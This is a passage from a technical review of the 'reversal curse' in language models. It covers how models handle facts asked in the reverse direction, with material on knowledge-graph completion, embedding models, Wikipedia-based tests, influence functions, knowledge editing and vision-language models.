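*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that people rarely use sentences symmetrically, even when the relation seems symmetric. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". A model trained on human writing might therefore often be right to treat a sentence and its reversal differently. This argument is persuasive for comparisons, where the order shows which thing is the standard. It does little to justify a model's failure to name Vera Lund as Paul Reyes's spouse when it can name Paul Reyes as Vera Lund's,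 since the marriage is the same fact in either order.

### Training a model to tell the difference

Yuan and Vlachos tried to teach models which relations still hold when the subject and object are swapped. Their dataset has 400,000 sentence pairs covering 14 Wikidata relations, including "is a sibling of", "is the mother of" and "is part of". Each pair contains a statement and its swapped version, and the model judges whether the first supports or contradicts the second. A second version of the dataset replaces the names with codes such as Q7024230, so the model cannot rely on knowing the people or places.

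Before training, RoBERTa-large scored 48.3% with names and 49.7% with codes, where guessing would give 50%. A version already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did only slightly better, at 51.2% and 56.7%.

The training adjusts how the model represents a sentence as a vector (a list of numbers). The usual measures of similarity between two vectors give the same result in either order, so Yuan and Vlachos gave each label, "supports" and "contradicts", its own vector. To score a label, they combine its vector with that of the first sentence and measure how close the result is to the vector of the second. Training moves the two closer together for the correct label and further apart for the wrong one.

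In another version there are no label vectors. The model compares a new pair with pairs from the training data and takes the majority label of the closest ones. The researchers tried this with the fixed distance measure and with one that the model learned for itself, and compared all three methods with ordinary fine-tuning. Every method reached 100% on both versions of the test, but they differed in how many examples they needed and how much they damaged the model's performance on MNLI, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another:

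| Method | Training examples | Drop on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Label vectors | 48 | 5.8% |
| Closest examples, fixed distance | 64 | 7.7% |
| Closest examples, learned distance | 400 | 21.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 336 | 11.2% |

The training and test data covered the same 14 relations, each with one fixed wording. To get a perfect score after 48 examples, a model only had to learn that "is a sibling of" goes with one label and "is the mother of" with the other, and about three examples of each relation were enough. Yuan and Vlachos consider the problem far from solved because their sentences vary so little. A better test would use relations the model had not seen in training, such as "is married to" or "is taller than".

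The labels probably explain much of the difference from BERT's 85.15% over-reversal. Yuan and Vlachos labelled swapped sentences as false, whereas BERT's training data only omitted the reversed facts. The latter is closer to training on ordinary text, which seldom includes denials such as "Cora is not her mother's mother."

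## Completing knowledge-graph triples from either end

Knowledge graphs have gaps; for example, a graph may record where a scientist was born but not where she worked. Knowledge-graph completion, or link prediction, is the task of filling in the missing end of a triple. The query is (head, relation, ?) if the tail is missing and (?, relation, tail) if the head is missing.

Researchers in this field have therefore tested facts from both ends for years. Their results reveal less about directional failure than one might expect, because many papers report only the average of the two scores, and one query is often harder than the other for reasons unrelated to direction.

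Which item in a triple is the head depends on how the database names its relations, since (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, has capital, Paris) state the same fact. A head query is therefore a backward query only if the model's training text put the head first. For this reason, *The Factorization Curse* (2024), whose reversal test uses Wikipedia, checks which item comes first in the passage.

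A third kind of query, (head, ?, tail), leaves out the relation. Efeoglu and Paschke used this kind and cite several studies in which classifiers did worse when the options included both a relation and its inverse. But the query supplies both ends, so it doesn't test whether a model can recall either one. ConvRe doesn't test this either. It draws its triples from similar graphs but tests whether a model can read a definition.

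### Ranking the candidates

Safavi and Koutra (2020) describe the standard procedure in *CoDEx*. The tester hides one end of a triple, and the model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The tester then ranks the entities by score, notes the position of the correct one, and repeats this for the other end.

Suppose the test triple is (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), and the graph already records that Alfred Tarski and Benoit Mandelbrot were born in Warsaw. A model might produce these rankings:

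| Position | (Marie Curie, born in, ?) | (?, born in, Warsaw) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | Alfred Tarski |
| 2 | Warsaw | Frédéric Chopin |
| 3 | Kraków | Benoit Mandelbrot |
| 4 | Vienna | Nicolaus Copernicus |
| 5 | Berlin | Marie Curie |

Warsaw has rank 2. Curie has rank 5, but Tarski and Mandelbrot, ranked above her, are also correct answers, so counting them against the model would be unfair. Testers therefore remove the other answers that the graph lists as true, a step called filtering. This moves Curie up to rank 3. Chopin and Copernicus stay in the ranking because they were born elsewhere.

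Hits@k is the share of queries for which the correct answer is among the top k. Here Hits@1 is 0% and Hits@3 is 100%. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/rank over all N queries:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N) = (1/2) × (1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.42

Without filtering, it would be 0.35. Filtering only works for facts that the graph contains. If Mandelbrot's birthplace were missing, he would stay in the ranking and Curie would be fourth.

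Ties can also distort evaluation results. Clouatre, Trempe and colleagues (2020) point out in *MLMLM* that some earlier papers ranked the correct answer first among candidates with equal scores, so a model that gave every candidate the same score would have looked perfect.

### How embedding models represent direction

Graph-embedding models learn a vector for each entity and parameters (often another vector) for each relation. A formula combines these into a score for each triple, and this formula determines which relations the model can represent.

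TransE, one of the simplest embedding models, gives a triple a high score if h + r is close to t, where h, r and t are the vectors of the head, relation and tail. The converse relation is then −r, since t − r is approximately h. Symmetric relations are a problem because if h + r = t and t + r = h, then r must be zero and h must equal t. Two countries with diplomatic relations, for example, would need identical vectors.

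DistMult has the opposite problem: it treats every relation as symmetric, much as BERT did after training on invented facts. Its score is the sum of the products hᵢrᵢtᵢ, which stays the same when h and t change places.

ComplEx solves both problems with complex numbers, which have a real part and a multiple of i, the square root of −1. Its score is the real part of the sum of rᵢhᵢt̄ᵢ, where the bar reverses the sign of the i part. With vectors of length one, let h = 1 and t = 1 + i:

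| Relation | Score of (h, r, t) | Score of (t, r, h) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r = i | 1 | −1 |
| r = −i | −1 | 1 |

The first relation is symmetric, and the other two are converses of each other. Safavi and Koutra compared several models on "diplomatic relation", the most common symmetric relation in their smallest graph. ComplEx had an MRR of 0.859 and TransE only 0.281, as expected from their formulas.

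Another solution works with any formula. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) explains that researchers can add an inverse relation r⁻¹, often called a reciprocal relation, for each relation r and turn the head query (?, r, t) into the tail query (t, r⁻¹, ?). For every training triple, such as (Paris, capital of, France), the model also trains on the inverse triple, in this case (France, capital of⁻¹, Paris).

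Training this way covers each fact from both ends, so the order of the training data cannot cause a reversal curse, and the model does not have to infer the converse. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues gave a language model job facts in both orders, the gap between the two directions nearly disappeared.

### Why benchmarks leave out inverse relations

If a graph contains both "capital of" and "has capital", a random split can put (Paris, capital of, France) in the training set and (France, has capital, Paris) in the test set. A model can then get the test triple right just by learning that the two relations are inverses and looking up the training triple. This problem, called inverse leakage, affected FB15K, a popular benchmark built from the Freebase knowledge graph. Many of its test triples reversed training triples. Its successor, FB15K-237, cut the number of relations from 1,345 to 237.

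Safavi and Koutra took the same precaution with CoDEx, a set of three graphs drawn from Wikidata with about 36,000, 206,000 and 612,000 triples. They removed any relation whose entity pairs overlapped with another relation's by more than 50%, in either order.

Removing these relations makes sense if the aim is to predict new facts, but it also removes the best test of reversal. A language model with the reversal curse fails to make the inference that made FB15K too easy for embedding models. A dataset that keeps these relations would be more useful for studying the curse, provided that the model had not already seen the facts elsewhere.

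CoDEx still allows a test of symmetric relations. Safavi and Koutra counted a relation as symmetric if at least half of its pairs also occur in the opposite order, and found five: "diplomatic relation", "shares border with", "sibling", "spouse" and "unmarried partner". These make up 17.5% of the triples in the smallest graph and 4.0% and 3.3% in the other two. FB15K-237 does not allow this test, because its creators deleted every test triple whose two entities were directly linked in the training data.

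### Queries with many answers

Marie Curie has one birthplace, but many people were born in Warsaw. Researchers classify relations by how many tails each head has and how many heads each tail has. *A Pluggable Common Sense-Enhanced Framework for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) classifies a relation, such as "born in", as N-to-1 if its tails have more than 1.5 heads on average but its heads have fewer than 1.5 tails. A 1-to-N relation is the opposite, such as (country, president of, person) in *Joint Representation Learning of Text and Knowledge for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2016), since a country has had many presidents. The other two classes are 1-to-1 and N-to-N.

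The end with many possible answers is usually harder to predict, even for models without any left-to-right bias. *Orthogonal Relation Transforms with Graph Context Modeling for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) describes these as the difficult cases for embedding models. (It uses the labels "1-to-N" and "N-to-1" the other way round.)

A model can predict tails much more accurately than heads without learning anything about individual entities. In FB15K-237, 78.4% of the tails for the relation "gender" are "male". A model that always predicts "male" will therefore get most of these tail queries right, but it cannot identify the missing head in (?, gender, male) from among thousands of men.

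Safavi and Koutra built a baseline that ranks candidates by how often they fill the same end of the same relation in training. On FB15K-237, its MRR was 0.236, compared with 0.356 for the best embedding model. On the medium-sized CoDEx graph, which has far fewer lopsided relations, the baseline scored 0.135 and the best model scored 0.337.

The frequency of the answer matters for language models too. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on a graph of materials. The original graph stated every fact in both directions, for example that titanium dioxide is piezoelectric and that piezoelectricity is a property of titanium dioxide. But the dataset kept only the five most common objects for each subject and relation, so many facts presumably survived in only one direction. The model's accuracy rose steadily with how often the answer occurred as an object, but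 the frequency of the subject made no discernible difference, so a rare material is harder for the model to produce than a common property.

### Head and tail scores of language models

Embedding models have to predict test triples that are absent from their training data. A language model's training data may include the same fact from Wikipedia, so the task partly tests the model's stored knowledge.

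Yao, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, fine-tuned Llama models on triples written as text. They prompted for tails with unfinished sentences, such as "Steve Jobs founded", and for heads with questions, such as who founded Apple. Their best model, whose prompt also included five related entities, named the missing entity 31.5% of the time on WN18RR, a benchmark built from WordNet. This figure averages heads and tails, so it could mean 31.5% at each end, or 63% at one end and 0% at the other. The scoring also accepted only the expected name, which puts the end with many correct answers at a disadvantage.

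Many other studies test completion from only one end. For example, *MuCo-KGC* (2025), which uses BERT, and *Conditional Diffusion Guided Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Domain Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) evaluate only tail prediction.

Clouatre and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WN18RR to fill in a hidden entity at either end of a triple, and it got an MRR of 0.60 on tails and 0.40 on heads. Left-to-right training cannot explain the gap, because RoBERTa is a masked model that reads the context on both sides, and it was trained on both kinds of query.

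They found that many of the worst errors involved hypernyms. For example, when the model had to find a word whose broader term is "mediator", it ranked the expected answer, "matchmaker", 14,108th, behind sensible guesses such as "interpreter" and "diplomat". A word usually has one or two broader terms but may have dozens of narrower ones, so these errors again seem to arise because the question has many reasonable answers. A similar gap on WN18RR in an autoregressive model would therefore not be evidence of the reversal curse.

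*Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks* (Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues, 2025) tested models without fine-tuning by asking them for the missing end of incomplete triples taken from a set of database questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two knowledge graphs, DBpedia and Wikidata.

| Model | DBpedia, tail missing | DBpedia, head missing | Wikidata, tail missing | Wikidata, head missing |
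|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 28.8 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.6 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2 | 26.4 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.2 | 25.5 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Tails were easier to complete than heads in nine of the twelve comparisons. An end with many correct answers should not have been harder for the models, because Ranaldi and colleagues checked each answer against the database and accepted any that made a true triple. If anything, this rule makes that end easier.

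The gap is still weak evidence of a directional failure. The head and tail queries seem to come from different facts, since a question about a city's mayor leaves the tail open and a question about a director's films leaves the head open. The models also had to answer with the database's identifiers. In Wikidata these are codes (the Moon is Q405), so a model that could name the right entity might still fail to give its code. On DBpedia, where the identifiers are readable, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on heads.

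Another test by Ranaldi and colleagues does use the same facts in both directions. DBpedia sorts things into classes; for example, "politician" is a subclass of "person". The researchers gave a model a class and asked for all its direct subclasses, then gave it each subclass and asked for the parent class. For the four most common classes, which have 72 subclasses in total, GPT-4 listed only 54% of the subclasses but identified the parent class for 94%, although the researchers had expected the second task to require more abstraction.

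This 40-point gap may not be directional either. Listing 36 subclasses of "person" from memory is a long task, and a model may stop early. In the other direction, the model can work out that a politician is a person without having memorized anything about DBpedia. To separate these causes, a tester could ask GPT-4 about one candidate at a time, checking whether the model identifies it as a direct subclass of "person", although this would test recognition instead of recall.

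### One head query in two wordings

Embedding researchers routinely turn head queries into tail queries. In *In-Context Learning with Topological Information for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, Sehwag, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2024) tested whether doing the same helps GPT-4, using 2,902 triples. They compared asking for the head directly, as in (?, died in, United States), with putting the word "inverse" before the relation and asking for the tail, as in (United States, inverse died in, ?), and found no significant difference.

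This result does not show that GPT-4 predicts heads as well as tails. Both wordings supply the United States and ask for the person, so they are two versions of the same head query. If the training text had always named the person first, both would be backward queries and the reversal curse should affect them equally. We would therefore expect no difference between the wordings with or without the curse.

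The prompts in this comparison did not contain the missing facts or their neighbors in the graph. They gave at most the type of the answer and the chains of relations that could connect the two types. So GPT-4 had to rely mostly on stored knowledge, and a real comparison of heads with tails would have been informative.

The published counts do not establish how much GPT-4's accuracy differs between heads and tails. For GPT-4 without hints, Sehwag and colleagues report 4 correct first answers out of 2,902, but do not make clear whether 4 is the total or the difference between the two wordings. GPT-4's Hits@1 over heads and tails together was 13.2%. If 4 is the total for heads, GPT-4 got about 0.1% of heads and 26% of tails right. If it is the difference, the two wordings worked almost equally well, and the gap between heads and tails remains unknown.

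### Training on triples in a known order

The best way to tell a directional failure from a hard query is to control the order of the training text, by training one copy of a model on sentences that put the head first and another on sentences that put the tail first. A query that is hard because it has many correct answers will be hard for both copies, whereas a directional failure will move from one end of the triple to the other.

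A simpler method is to choose facts for which the backward query has fewer answers. In the parent-to-child experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the backward questions asked for a parent. A child has only two biological parents, so the number of possible answers cannot explain why the model almost always failed. It also cannot explain why the models of Zhu and colleagues did badly on "Who is the father of B?", which has one answer.

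Low scores at both ends need a different explanation. A small model fine-tuned on a large graph may lack the capacity to store it. When Zhu and colleagues increased the training data to more than 100,000 sets of facts, the models' recall of stated facts approached zero, and networks with more layers did better.

Some researchers add reversed facts to the training data as a precaution. *Chain of History* (2024) does this for graphs of dated facts, on the assumption that the reversal curse also affects structured data. One version of its prompts marks the reversed facts with the word "reverse", much like the reciprocal relations in embedding models.

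A language model may also be able to learn the converse of a relation without seeing every fact reversed. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on invented knowledge graphs developed a bilinear structure, in which a relation acts on the vectors of two entities much as it does in DistMult and ComplEx. Models with this structure could infer reversed facts that were missing from their training data. But training on a graph does not guarantee this ability. Zhu and colleagues also trained models on invented graphs, and those models still had trouble with backward questions.

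## Facts taught in one order by ordinary text or by editing a model

The clearest evidence of the reversal curse so far comes from invented facts, each stated in one short sentence. In ordinary text, a fact may appear among many others in a paragraph, and a different article may state it in the opposite order. To find out whether the asymmetry persists in such text, researchers have fine-tuned models on Wikipedia passages, estimated which training texts make an answer more likely, and changed single facts inside trained models.

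### Wikipedia passages matched with triples

*The Factorization Curse* introduces WikiReversal, a test that uses GenWiki. GenWiki is a collection of 1.3 million Wikipedia passages, labeled with the entities in each passage and the DBpedia relations between them. If a passage begins "Paris is the capital of France", the triple (Paris, capital of, France) is forward because its head, Paris, comes before its tail, France. If the graph listed the fact as (France, has capital, Paris), the triple would be backward, and the researchers would leave it out.

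Templates turn each forward triple into two questions. For example, the forward question gives Paris and asks for the country, and the backward question gives France and asks for the capital. The researchers kept only relations with at least 500 examples and removed questions with more than one correct answer.

They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open autoregressive model, and trained three much smaller models from scratch, one to predict the next token and two to restore hidden tokens. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

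| Model | Training objective | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Predict the next token | 21 | 5.2 |
| Small model | Predict the next token | 14 | 4.3 |
| Small model | Restore hidden tokens, with a fixed share hidden | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Small model | Restore hidden tokens, with a varying share hidden | 11 | 7.9 |

The asymmetry persists in real text, where both left-to-right models answered three to four times as many forward questions as backward ones. The model trained with a fixed share of hidden tokens had almost no gap, but mainly because it learned little in either direction.

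Part of the gap could come from the questions, since the tail of a triple is often easy to guess, such as a large country. The model in the last row was asked the same questions and its gap was only about 3 points, compared with nearly 10 for the small left-to-right model, so guessing is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The left-to-right models still scored above zero when tested backwards, whereas the same kind of model scored exactly zero in the paper's experiments on invented data. This is probably because other texts state some of the same facts in the opposite order. Mistral's results support this explanation, because its backward accuracy was about the same at the start and end of fine-tuning. It had apparently learned those answers in pretraining, and the new passages added little or nothing. The small model had no pretraining, so its 4.3% must come from reversed statements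 elsewhere in its training text or from lucky guesses.

WikiReversal is therefore most informative about what a model learns from new documents, such as a company's internal files, and less so about famous facts, which pretraining data usually contains in both orders.

### Which training texts make an answer more likely

Another approach starts from an answer and works back to the training data. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. An influence function uses the finished model to estimate the effect of adding a text to the training data. Measuring the effect directly would require retraining the model with the text added, which would take far too much computation to repeat for many texts.

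Let θ be the model's weights, f(θ) the log-probability of the answer, and L(z, θ) the loss on a text z, which is high if the model predicts z badly. If z had slightly more weight in training, the answer's log-probability would change in proportion to

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The term −∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. The matrix H measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push where it would disturb the model's other predictions most. Finally, ∇f(θ) converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability. A text has a high influence if learning it would make the answer more likely. (For models of this size, the researchers had to approximate H.)

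One of their prompts was "The first President of the United States was", with "George Washington" as the answer. The most influential texts consistently mentioned the presidency before Washington's name, even for larger models, where the wording of these texts varied a great deal.

This could simply reflect how people write about Washington, so Grosse and colleagues also composed sentences about an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and estimated how much each would help the model complete it. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. The influence fell considerably when the name came first, and to almost nothing when the name was removed. The influence that remained with the name first did not change when they deleted the part about the presidency, so it came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the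 fact about him. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same pattern.

The effect extends to translation, which is a skill and not a single fact. For a prompt that asked for an English passage in Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential texts had English followed by its Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin first cut their influence at least tenfold. In an example that the researchers print in full, the fall looks smaller:

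| Version of the text | Influence |
|---|---|
| English, then Mandarin | 0.116 |
| Mandarin, then English | 0.030 |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 |

But the Mandarin alone accounts for 0.020 of each score. If the contributions are additive, including the English raised the influence by 0.096 when it came first and by 0.010 when it came second, again close to a tenfold difference. Models can translate in both directions, and these estimates suggest that they learn each direction largely from texts that present the languages in that order.

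Influence functions are the most direct evidence about pretraining, because they apply to facts and skills that a model acquired from ordinary text. But Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data and considered only some of the network's layers. More importantly, the method estimates the effect of a small change to the final weights, so it could miss a slower reorganization during training that lets a model generalize across word orders, as the researchers point out. A low influence for reversed texts also does not mean that the model will fail a backward question about Washington, since many other texts state that fact in the order the question needs.

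### Changing one fact inside a model

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model without retraining it, for example to correct an error or replace an outdated answer. A well-known method, ROME, treats part of the network as a memory in which a key retrieves a value. To make a model complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England", ROME uses the activity that the word "Paris" produces in a chosen layer as the key. It then adjusts that layer's weights so that this key retrieves a value leading to "England".

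Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested whether such a change also affects the converse. (The study was first titled *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, and its current version includes newer models.) After the edit about Paris, they asked "What is the capital of England?", which the model should now answer with Paris to be consistent. They also asked, as a yes/no question, whether the capital of England is Paris. They used the open question only for relations whose reverse has a single answer, and kept only edits for which the model originally gave the true answer, in this case London, so every model scored zero before editing.

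The table shows the percentage of consistent answers after editing Llama 3 8B. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples, without changing the weights. WISE stores the new facts in a separate memory.

| Method | Question in the edited direction | Open reverse question | Yes/no reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
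| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| WISE | 98.6 | 4.1 | 41.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

Alibaba's more recent Qwen3 8B did much the same, with 0.3% on open reverse questions after ROME and 48.2% with IKE.

These tests are harder than the ones on invented celebrities because the new answer has to compete with an old one. The edit includes no statement that London is no longer the capital of England. Still, the probabilities showed little sign of partial learning. Xu and colleagues found that most methods left the desired answer no more likely than before, or made it less likely. The probability of the original answer also hardly changed. So the edits seem to have had no effect on the converse, much as fine-tuning on a celebrity's description left the correct name no more likely than a random one.

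The better scores on yes/no questions are weak evidence that the model learned the converse. A question about whether Paris is the capital of England contains "Paris", the key that ROME edited. The model can therefore answer by recalling the fact forward, from Paris to England, as with the multiple-choice questions about celebrities. The edit might also make the model more likely to say yes whenever both names appear.

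Competition from the old answer probably also explains why IKE did much worse than the prompts in the 2023 experiments, where models reversed an invented fact almost perfectly. When Xu and colleagues sorted 1,000 of Llama 3's responses with IKE, about half were consistent with the edit and most of the others reverted to the original fact. When one prompt stated that Hoagy Carmichael wrote the song "Tainted Love", for example, the model still named the real songwriter, Ed Cobb. These errors are failures to override stored knowledge with the prompt, like the failures on redefined words, rather than failures to reverse a fact.

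The researchers also edited the definitions of 902 concepts and asked yes/no questions in the reverse direction. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 8B accepted 98.1% of the new definitions in the direction of the edit, but only 36.6% in reverse. So the problem extends beyond named people and places, although these scores have the same weakness as the other yes/no results.

### Siblings and the ripple effects of an edit

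Symmetric relations also test editing. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, the edited model should also name Prince as Nicholas's sibling. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) includes cases like this in RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether facts that follow from an edit change with it. The results cover only successful edits, and only related questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

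Their category for logical consequences combines symmetry with other rules. For example, if a building is in Rome and Rome is now in France, the building is in France. Symmetric relations have no separate score, so the results show only that editing often fails to produce logical consequences in general. Averaged over three sets of edits, GPT-2 got 26.5% of these questions right after ROME, 29.0% after MEMIT (a version of ROME for editing many facts at once) and 39.1% after MEND, which uses a second network to adjust the weights.

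The scores also depended heavily on whose facts the researchers edited. The table compares ROME with simply stating the new fact in the prompt, again for logical consequences:

| Model and method | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 53.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 7B, ROME | 54.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 7B, fact in the prompt | 71.1 | 57.2 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. An edit may also compete with facts learned in training, since the training text contains far more about a celebrity's real siblings than about an obscure person's.

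Copying could inflate some of these scores. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that for 31.9% of the RippleEdits questions about related facts in its test set, the edited fact contains the answer word for word. This is always true for a symmetric relation. For example, the statement that Nicholas is Prince's sibling contains "Prince", the answer to the question about Nicholas's sibling. When that statement is in the prompt, a model can copy the other name, as in the tests on invented friends.

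### One record of a fact or two

Most models correctly answer both "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris is the capital of which country?" A model could do this with one record of the fact that it can use in either direction, or with two separate records learned from texts that state the fact in different orders. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these possibilities, but editing the model can help, because if there is only one record, an edit made in one direction should change the answers in both.

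The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that models keep separate records for the two directions of a fact, but they are not conclusive. A method like ROME changes only what one key retrieves, and a question that starts from England may never produce that key. The edit might therefore miss a record elsewhere in the network that both directions share. Ordinary fine-tuning does not target a particular key and also failed, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

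Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited two masked diffusion models that read in both directions, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, using the questions of Xu and colleagues. For a forward edit, they hid the new object and trained the model to restore it from the subject. For an edit in both directions, they also hid the subject and trained the model to restore it from the new object. In the most thorough version, they fitted each direction to many variants of the statement, with parts of the relation also hidden.

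| Edit | LLaDA, open reverse | LLaDA, yes/no reverse | Dream, open reverse | Dream, yes/no reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 18.2 |
| Forward only | 22.5 | 38.9 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| Both directions | 42.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 44.1 |
| Both directions, many variants | 63.2 | 55.6 | 83.6 | 55.8 |

(The scores without an edit are above zero because the models already preferred some of the target answers, so the gains matter more than the levels.)

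A forward edit had no effect on open reverse questions, even in models that can use the context on both sides. It did raise the yes/no scores, as expected if those questions let the model recall forward from the subject. Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly each question activated the edit in LLaDA. With a forward edit alone, an open reverse question activated 8% of the change on average, compared with about 61% for a rephrased forward question. Adding the reverse edit raised the figure for reverse questions to 56%. The improvement in the last two rows therefore comes from explicitly teaching the model the converse, and is not evidence that the model inferred it.

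In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models answered backward questions correctly on four reversal benchmarks only if training had made them predict the item the question asks for. Even when models could answer in both directions, their internal representations were consistent with a separate entry for each direction.

Small models can sometimes avoid the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* trained models with about 206 million weights on 1,000 invented families, leaving out the "father" and "mother" facts for half of them. The results depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Every model trained with a weak penalty had the reversal curse, but with a stronger penalty some models inferred the missing facts almost perfectly, while others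 still failed.

The researchers then made 50 edits to each model, each replacing one woman's husband, and asked about the new husband's wife and children. Models with and without the reversal curse learned the edited fact almost perfectly, but only those without it generally also updated the related facts, including the converse. Across models, success on the related facts correlated strongly with how well a bilinear formula described the model's internal representations (R² = 0.939). Because the models divide into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, the correlation could be this strong even if the two measures don't rise together within each group.

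This is good evidence that an autoregressive network can represent a fact so that one edit changes both directions, but it does not show that large pretrained models do. The invented families had only eight relations, all stated in the same format, and half of the families supplied complete examples of how those relations fit together. Ordinary pretraining text is much less regular, and the researchers leave open whether large models develop the same structure.

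For now, a practical solution is to work out the consequences of an edit and add them explicitly. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes a system that does this with logical rules. For example, if an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the system applies the rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother. It queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets the answer "Mary", and edits Alice's father and mother together. The same procedure could add the converse of every edit. Rules for converses are reliable because a converse follows by definition, whereas a father's spouse is not always the child's mother.

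## From image to name and from name to image

A fact about a person can pair their name with a photograph instead of a written description. A vision-language model that answers "Maya Holt" when shown a photograph of a certain woman has learned to get from her appearance to her name. The reverse task is to recall her appearance from her name.

The model answers only in text, so it cannot draw Maya Holt. A tester can instead show it four photographs and ask which one is her, or show it no photographs and ask what color her hair is. The second test is stricter, because with four photographs in view, the model could name the person in each and pick the one whose name matches. That uses only the direction it learned, from image to name, as with the multiple-choice questions about invented celebrities.

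The usual design of these models gives some reason to expect trouble. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how an adapter converts the output of a pretrained image encoder into vectors that a pretrained language model can process alongside words. Training then rewards the model only for predicting text, so even if a web page prints a name above a picture, the model gets no practice in going from the name to the picture. Much of what it knows about how named things look may therefore come from written descriptions.

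### Direction and modality

In a question about Maya Holt, her name can be the cue or the answer, and her appearance can be shown in an image or described in text.

| | Appearance as an image | Appearance as text |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the name | Who is the woman in this photograph? | Who has pink hair and wears a scarf? |
| Away from the name | Which of these photographs shows Maya Holt? | What color is Maya Holt's hair? |

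The rows differ in direction and the columns differ in modality. A test of the reversal curse has to train a model in the top row and question it in the bottom row. Most published experiments with images change only the modality, or change both modality and direction.

### Names learned from photographs or descriptions

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people, each with a name, a set of visible features and a three-digit favorite number. For each person, an image generator made 100 training photographs and one test photograph, and a language model wrote the same number of descriptions. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B to name the people from photographs alone or descriptions alone, then tested it on new examples of both.

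The table gives the percentage of correct names. The ranges cover three versions of each model, which also learned the favorite numbers in different ways.

| Learned names from | Tested on a description | Tested on a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100 | 35–36 |
| Photographs | 62–68 | 100 |

The names carried over only partly between modalities, and better from photographs to descriptions than the other way round. Some of the correct answers may have been educated guesses, because the researchers chose names to suit each person's sex and background. A model that matched names only to those traits, which have 16 combinations, could get up to about 16% of the names right.

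This experiment tests a change of modality rather than a reversal. Every question asks for the name, so all the scores belong in the top row of the grid.

Larger versions of Gemma 3 did better in both modalities, but the relation between the two scores hardly changed. Adding captioned pictures narrowed the gap when they closely resembled the training data, but not when they were everyday photographs.

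The names also seem partly tied to the modality in which the model learned them. Wen and colleagues retrained their models on the same people with new names. If a model had learned the original names from photographs, retraining it on descriptions mostly changed its answers to descriptions and barely changed its answers to photographs. This resembles the edits that changed a fact in only one direction, except that here both questions ask for the name.

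### Reaching a number through a name

The favorite numbers allowed the researchers to test whether a model could combine two links that it had learned separately.

| Training | Question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph to name, name to number | Number, from a photograph | 65% |
| Description to name, name to number | Number, from a description | 11% |
| Photograph to name, photograph to number | Number, from the name | 7% |
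| Description to name, description to number | Number, from the name | 8% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty combining links, especially when they learned the names from descriptions. They do not discuss direction, but their results for photographs bear on it. A model that had learned to go from photograph to name and from name to number could get from a photograph to the number in two forward steps, and it succeeded 65% of the time. To get from the name to the number, a model that had learned both from photographs would have had to work back from the name to the person's appearance, and it succeeded only 7% of the time. Even those successes could be guesses, since a name narrows down the person's sex and background.

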